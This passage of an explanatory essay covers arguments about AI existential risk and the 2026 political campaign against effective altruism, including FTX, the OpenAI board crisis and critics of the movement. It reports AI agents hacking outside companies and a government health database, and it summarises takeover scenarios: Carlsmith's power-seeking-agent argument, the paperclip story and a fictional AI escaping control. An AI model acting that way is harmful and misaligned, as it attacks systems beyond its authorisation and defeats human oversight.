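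*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of existential risk from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. The researchers interpret the change as people updating their beliefs, which may well be right. But the audience had chosen to attend, and if one event can raise the median by 20 percentage points, people's estimates of such risks aren't very firm.

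### What analysts use instead

Professional analysis now relies much less on a single story. One alternative is to split the argument into claims and estimate each one given that the earlier claims are true, as Joe Carlsmith does. This makes it possible to see where critics disagree:

| Carlsmith's claim | Who would question it |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents will be possible by 2070 | Grba, who thinks nobody has shown that superintelligence is possible |
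| There will be strong incentives to build them | Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to stay in control of important decisions |
| Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | Garfinkel, who points to how well machines learn subtle behaviour |
| Some misaligned agents will seek power over people | Gallow and Thorstad, who doubt that convergence is so strong |
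| Humanity will lose control altogether | Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on many layers of defence |
| This would be an existential catastrophe | Hardly anyone |

If someone gives each of the six claims a 60% chance, multiplying them gives 0.6⁶, or about 5%. At 80% each, the result is 26%. Modest disagreements about each claim therefore produce very different results, and the method misses any route to disaster that doesn't depend on all six. But it helps by requiring critics to say which claim is wrong.

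The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, distinguishes decisive risk, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken political and economic systems until they can't withstand a shock. The paperclip story covers only decisive risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would shift attention towards accumulative risk, though they doubt it would end in extinction.

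Work on gradual disempowerment describes a similar decline. Governments and companies have to take some account of ordinary people because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI takes over most of those roles, people could gradually lose influence, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks. Even a complete solution to the problem in the paperclip story would not remove this danger.

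For nearer dangers, analysts use threat models, which specify who or what might cause harm, what abilities and resources it would need, what steps it would take and where someone could stop it. Unlike the paperclip story, a threat model can be tested and shown to be wrong. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, groups the dangers of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and treats loss of control as one kind of malfunction.

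Yudkowsky and Soares have kept the older style. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* introduces its arguments with parables, and its middle section follows a fictional AI called Sable as it escapes control and eventually destroys humanity. The parables explain the premises clearly to people who would never read a technical report. But the title states its prediction as nearly certain, and supporting it requires evidence about how training works and how AI companies behave, which parables cannot provide.

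## Why did effective altruism become a political target, and what did the attacks achieve?

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. The Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism, which it blamed for the alarm. Many people outside Silicon Valley already knew the movement's name from two earlier scandals.

### FTX and the OpenAI board

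Sam Bankman-Fried was once the public face of effective altruism. MacAskill had lunch with him in 2012 and became his moral adviser, as Torres recounts in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Bankman-Fried made a fortune in cryptocurrency and said he would give it away. But his exchange, FTX, had been secretly passing customers' deposits to his trading firm, Alameda Research. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Scharpf puts the fraud at $8 billion in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026). A judge later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

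The movement had given Bankman-Fried a reason to get rich and a reputation for selflessness, and he had given it money and promised much more. People still disagree about how much the movement's leaders should have noticed. The Longterm Wiki links to a Semafor report from a week after the bankruptcy that an effective altruism group had debated his ethics in 2018.

They also disagree about whether the movement's way of reasoning encouraged him. Someone who cares only about expected value should accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling a fortune and a 49% chance of losing it all, because on average the fortune grows by 2%. After ten such bets, the fortune is on average 22% larger, but the chance of having any money left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. A donor who thinks like this could easily ruin other people. However, the calculation does not justify lying to customers about where their money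 is, and somebody who donates part of an ordinary salary has no customer deposits to gamble with.

The movement is still arguing about the affair. According to Jacobin, the fundraising body Manifund recently hired Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive and a convicted fraudster, amid considerable uproar.

The other scandal came in November 2023, a year after the bankruptcy, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, had worked at Open Philanthropy, and many commentators blamed effective altruism. Ped30's *WSJ* (2023) reposted a Wall Street Journal headline from that week, "Two strikes against 'effective altruism'".

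The board's ties to the movement are undisputed, but it is unclear whether they explain Altman's dismissal. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. The journalist Garrison Lovely questioned whether effective altruism was to blame, and drew parallels between Altman's story and Bankman-Fried's.

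The crisis also popularised a rival slogan, "effective accelerationism", for people who want AI to advance faster. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both philosophies as a veneer over Silicon Valley's usual impulses.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September, two months before he would have received his shares. He thought the AI companies were gambling with human survival. His post about it reached more than a hundred million people within a day, according to Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026).

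On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI development to slow down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for a slowdown, after a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies, as Curi and Caputo report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026).

Trump rejected the idea in a string of posts, one of which named Amodei. On Monday 14 September he wrote that the claim that AI would take over the world "is a Hoax", and called himself the nation's "Hoax Buster", according to Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). He compared fears about AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. The same day he made a surprise call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology summit, and told him that "The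 robots will not be taking over."

Early that week a Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and promised that the country would remain "AI DOMINANT". Scribner reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, described organisations linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation.

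Nolan and Forlini also quote the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military into submission. They don't date the remark, but it fits better with an older dispute between the administration and Anthropic, which began well before Amodei's essay. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands to drop its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September.

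*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) describes the "Americanism" post as seemingly unprompted, but it was not isolated. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was reporting that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy in pro-AI memes.

The following week a memo about the movement began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it for Axios, reported that its author was an unnamed Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House. AFP called it "a White House memo", which is less exact. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline", listed Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and called their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot".

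This overstates the role of Dario Amodei, who was an early supporter of the movement but not a founder. Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky is a real tie.

A separate brief against Amodei reached Axios a few days later. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reports that his opponents were circulating it to the White House, that it was not an internal document, and that its origin was unclear. Whoever wrote it imitated Trump's style of posting, down to a capitalised "WRONG!" after Amodei's prediction about job losses, and accused Amodei of "deep Democratic ties" and a long record of attacking the president.

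Trump had dinner with Amodei anyway, on Sunday 27 September, in their first one-on-one meeting. Asked beforehand about the slowdown, Trump said they would discuss it but that he was for "Let's go and let's win" (Constantin, 2026, *Let’s go and let’s win*).

### Shrimp instead of paperclips

Neither paperclips nor a basilisk appears in the passages Axios quotes from the memo and the later brief, or in the reported remarks by Trump, Michael, Hegseth and Sacks. But at least one official, Sriram Krishnan, knew of the basilisk and had discussed it inside the White House.

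The memo instead accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and now possible machine minds over Americans. Curi and Caputo report that it also covers abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without tying these to Amodei, and that it mentions Bankman-Fried.

These charges exaggerate beliefs that effective altruists do hold. Many think that a foreigner's life matters as much as a compatriot's, which is the point of Singer's drowning child thought experiment, and some campaign for shrimp welfare. But the organisations in Lucas Moore's data spent only about 10% of their money on animals of any kind in 2025, and someone who keeps the pledge to give away a tenth of their income still has nine tenths left for their family.

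Compact's *misanthropic altruism* puts the objection to impartiality more carefully. It begins with a parent who cares more about a daughter's smile than about a stranger's, and argues that obligations, like love, are tied to particular people and places. This is a serious objection to the view that everyone has the same moral claim on everyone else, but it doesn't count against AI safety, because a parent who puts their own child first still has reason to prevent an AI from killing everyone.

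The choice of shrimp supports those who worry about "weirdness points", because opponents used one unusual cause to discredit an unrelated one. A line about shrimp needs no explanation. Opponents may have avoided the paperclip story because it is hard to tell without describing how an AI could kill people, and the campaign's message was that nobody needed to worry about that.

### China and the money

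The administration also argues that the approach to AI safety associated with effective altruism would make America fall behind China. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, China could gain whatever military and economic advantages the best AI brings. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that rival states can match the leading models within months, America could lose its lead during even a short pause.

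The argument is strongest against a slowdown that America undertakes alone. But according to Nolan and Forlini, Trump rejected the idea of an international one. To oppose that, the administration has to show that China would refuse to join or would cheat. Felix Choussat has argued in the magazine AI Frontiers that the two countries could prevent cheating without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the main AI companies. That might work technically, but neither government seems likely to agree to it soon.

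The fear of China also fits awkwardly with the claim that AI risk is a hoax. Someone could consistently hold both views, because AI could decide wars without escaping its owners' control. But if AI is powerful enough to make losing the race a disaster, it is reasonable to ask what happens when it malfunctions. Nolan and Forlini mention another motive, a concern that slower progress could bring down a stock market lifted by AI shares.

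The other half of the case is about organised money. On the day of Trump's "hoax" posts, The Free Press published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* by Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence software company Palantir. Sankar (2026) calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compares its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and makes everyone else comply. Wang (2026) goes further in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in a student newspaper in late October, and alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for a government slowdown through political action committees, charities, research groups and campaigners.

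This complaint was already three years old. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) discussed a Politico investigation into how a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers had, in Politico's words, taken over Washington. Many of the facts behind the complaint are true. By Compact's count, six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism spent $1.25 billion in 2025, and money from Open Philanthropy paid for technology fellows in Congress.

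It is odd to call the network "unseen" when Coefficient Giving publishes its grants and critics take their figures from public databases. People who share a funder and a goal often coordinate, as campaigners on most issues do. Voters may reasonably want to know who funds the warnings, but that doesn't tell them whether the warnings are correct. The network's influence also doesn't easily explain why Altman and Musk, who compete with Anthropic, called for a slowdown in the same week as Amodei.

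Stan reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026) that Trump asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. They might be frightened, expect the rules to shut out smaller competitors, or both. His question is therefore a good reason to read any proposed law closely.

Coxon's resignation shows how hard it is to tell a conspiracy from a group of friends who share an opinion. Goertzel, who has long worked on general AI, argues that Coxon belonged to the network of AI pessimists before he joined OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that he timed his announcement with the network's support. If so, the story of a programmer who suddenly became frightened by his own work is misleading. But Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems sincere, and Coxon gave up his shares by leaving before he received them.

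### What effective altruists answered

Singer replied in October that the "Americanism" post showed more about the Defense Department than about the movement. He contrasted the lives donors had saved through charities recommended by GiveWell with the hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths he blames on the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He also argued that effective altruists were right to warn a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted. He cited recent hacks by AI agents, including one by OpenAI agents on an Australian government health database. Singer says he isn't a doomer and thinks AI can go well.

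The comparison with foreign aid is a strong answer to the claim that effective altruists don't care about people. It is less useful against the complaint that they put foreigners before citizens, because the people Singer mentions are mostly foreigners. He thinks they should count equally with citizens, and the size of the number will not persuade somebody who disagrees.

Singer also concedes a point to the other side, apparently without noticing, when he writes that effective altruists "have inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for a slower pace. Sankar and Sacks describe much the same influence but think it was bad.

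The Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that effective altruism's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that the movement could explain them better. In the report carried by eNCA, he says it would be "false to say EA is AI safety". He sees the attention as an opportunity because people are now curious about the movement. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that effective altruism has no leader, even if this means its story sometimes goes untold.

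### Too close to the companies

The administration accused effective altruists of trying to stop AI, while other critics said they couldn't stop it. Williams (2026) argues in the AI Frontiers essay *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. The essay appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

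Effective altruism does have a conflict of interest, because much of its future money may come from Anthropic's founders and staff. Torres expects Anthropic's flotation to bring the movement "billions and billions of dollars". An organisation that hopes for some of this money has a reason not to demand that Anthropic stop. That doesn't show that the money has kept anyone quiet, and some effective altruists have criticised the company loudly. But this kind of influence is hard to detect from outside, since a grantmaker can protect a donor by never funding the donor's critics.

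Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which has itself received money from Open Philanthropy. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he worries more about ideas than money. He argues that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total well-being, imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

Counting every mind equally could lead someone to prefer a future run by AIs. Suppose that future would contain a trillion happy minds, and a future run by people would contain ten billion. Even a 2% chance of the AI future would then be worth 20 billion minds in expectation, so that person would choose it over the certainty of the human future. Someone who gives special weight to humanity's survival would refuse the gamble.

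But the same arithmetic gives utilitarians a strong reason to be careful. If the future could last for millions of years, waiting a few decades to make AI safe would lose very little compared with a failure such as a paperclip maximizer, which would leave no happy minds. Hendrycks's concern therefore applies mostly to utilitarians who think that AIs will flourish whether or not people control them, or that somebody less careful will build advanced AI first. Nobody has counted how many such people work at AI companies.

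The left-wing magazines complain about money and power. In The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis writes that Silicon Valley's elite adopted the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. In Jacobin, Jacob Davis calculates that of the roughly $840 million Coefficient Giving granted in 2025, nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks and about $150 million to global health and development. Moore puts global health at about 35% of Coefficient's giving, or $350 million, so the size of the imbalance depends heavily on which grants one counts and how one classifies them.

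Davis also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests. In Davis's view, it isn't neglected, because Anthropic opened on the stock market at around $1.5 trillion, and it isn't tractable, because nobody has a technical plan for making advanced AI safe. But Anthropic's valuation is a poor measure of neglect, because it reflects what investors think a company that builds AI is worth, and only a small part of the company's spending goes on safety. Researchers can also make useful progress without a full plan, as medical researchers do with diseases they can't yet cure.

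Davis has a better argument about side effects. Techniques that researchers developed for safety, such as training models on people's judgements of their answers, have also made AI more capable and profitable. If this happens often enough, funding safety research could speed up the AI race it is meant to make less dangerous.

Scharpf, an economist who has spent two decades building social enterprises, disputes the movement's originality. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee were testing anti-poverty programmes with randomised trials before effective altruism existed, and won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2019. Scharpf is right about who did the research, which GiveWell depends on. But a donor who uses other people's trials to decide where to give still does some good, even if the idea isn't new.

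Scharpf also accuses Silicon Valley of using the movement to excuse recklessness, and gives Anthropic as an example. Its IPO prospectus contains over 90 pages of warnings, including one that the technology it is still building might endanger humanity's existence. American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so the warnings alone don't prove hypocrisy. Scharpf argues more convincingly that a promise to give away billions doesn't excuse taking such risks.

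These critics would find it hard to form an alliance. The memo's author thinks effective altruists care too much about poor foreigners, while Davis thinks they spend too little on them. Sacks fears that effective altruists will succeed in bringing about strict regulation, and Williams fears that they are too compromised to stop the companies. Gyauch-Lewis attacks the movement but also mocks the administration for its "unceasing hostility to both effectiveness and altruism". Hendrycks and the memo's author come closest to agreeing, since both object to putting machine minds ahead of people. But Hendrycks objects because he fears extinction, a fear the president calls a hoax.

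Even critics who share that objection disagree about whom it covers. Williams and Hendrycks both write about "successionism", the belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the word obscures a larger group who want to replace today's humans with radically transformed versions of themselves. Many of them want well-aligned AI because they need its help to do this, so Torres thinks solving alignment would not remove the danger.

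### Did the campaign backfire?

The attacks didn't shut Anthropic out of the White House. Its chief executive dined with the president three days after Axios published the memo, and Tom Brown, another co-founder, was due at a White House event two days after the dinner. The company later made what Scharpf calls a historic stock market debut. Effective altruism also seems to have survived the attention. Robinson told AFP, "We're on an up right now", citing attendance at the movement's October conference in New York, although people who attend such conferences are the least likely to be put off.

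The campaign's effect on public opinion is harder to judge. Nolan and Forlini write that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began, and cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. That is a large share for a view the president calls a hoax. But "at least a moderate risk" doesn't correspond to any particular probability, and the 63% could include people who are mildly uneasy as well as people who expect to die.

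A single poll can't show a rise, either. Pollsters would have to ask similar groups the same question before and after mid-September. Singer cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than two thirds of Americans expressed concern about how fast AI is developing. That is a different question, since someone could worry about the pace because of jobs, so the two results together don't show a trend.

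Even a clear rise wouldn't prove that the campaign had backfired, because other events at the time could have frightened people regardless of what the Defense Department did. The heads of leading AI companies said that their own technology needed slowing down, Coxon's post reached an enormous audience, and the public learned of more hacks by AI agents. There was also an election campaign and a growing populist backlash against AI.

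Suppose worry about AI rose from 55% to 63%. If it would have reached 60% without the attacks, they made things worse for the administration. If it would have reached 66%, they worked, even though worry went up. A national poll can't distinguish these cases. An experiment could come closer by showing the "Americanism" post to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone about AI.

National averages may also hide the campaign's intended effect. If the campaign made Republicans less worried and Democrats more worried, the average might hardly move, but Congress would find it harder to pass a law. Curi and Caputo describe concern about AI safety as bipartisan, and Nolan and Forlini report fears that the attacks could break up the emerging agreement. An administration that opposes regulation would count such a split as a success, whatever happened to the average.

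The evidence about effective altruism's own popularity is no stronger. Singer cites The Economist for the claim that the movement has majority support among people familiar with its principles, and contrasts this with Trump's approval rating of −26. But Trump's rating covers Americans in general, nearly all of whom know who he is, while the figure for effective altruism covers only people who know its principles. If, for example, 10% of Americans were familiar with the movement and 60% of them supported it, its supporters would make up 6% of the country.

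People who have chosen to learn about a philosophy are also more likely to sympathise with it. The campaign may weaken that link, because many Americans are now first hearing about effective altruism from its opponents. Support among those who know of the movement could then fall even if nobody who liked it in August has changed their mind.
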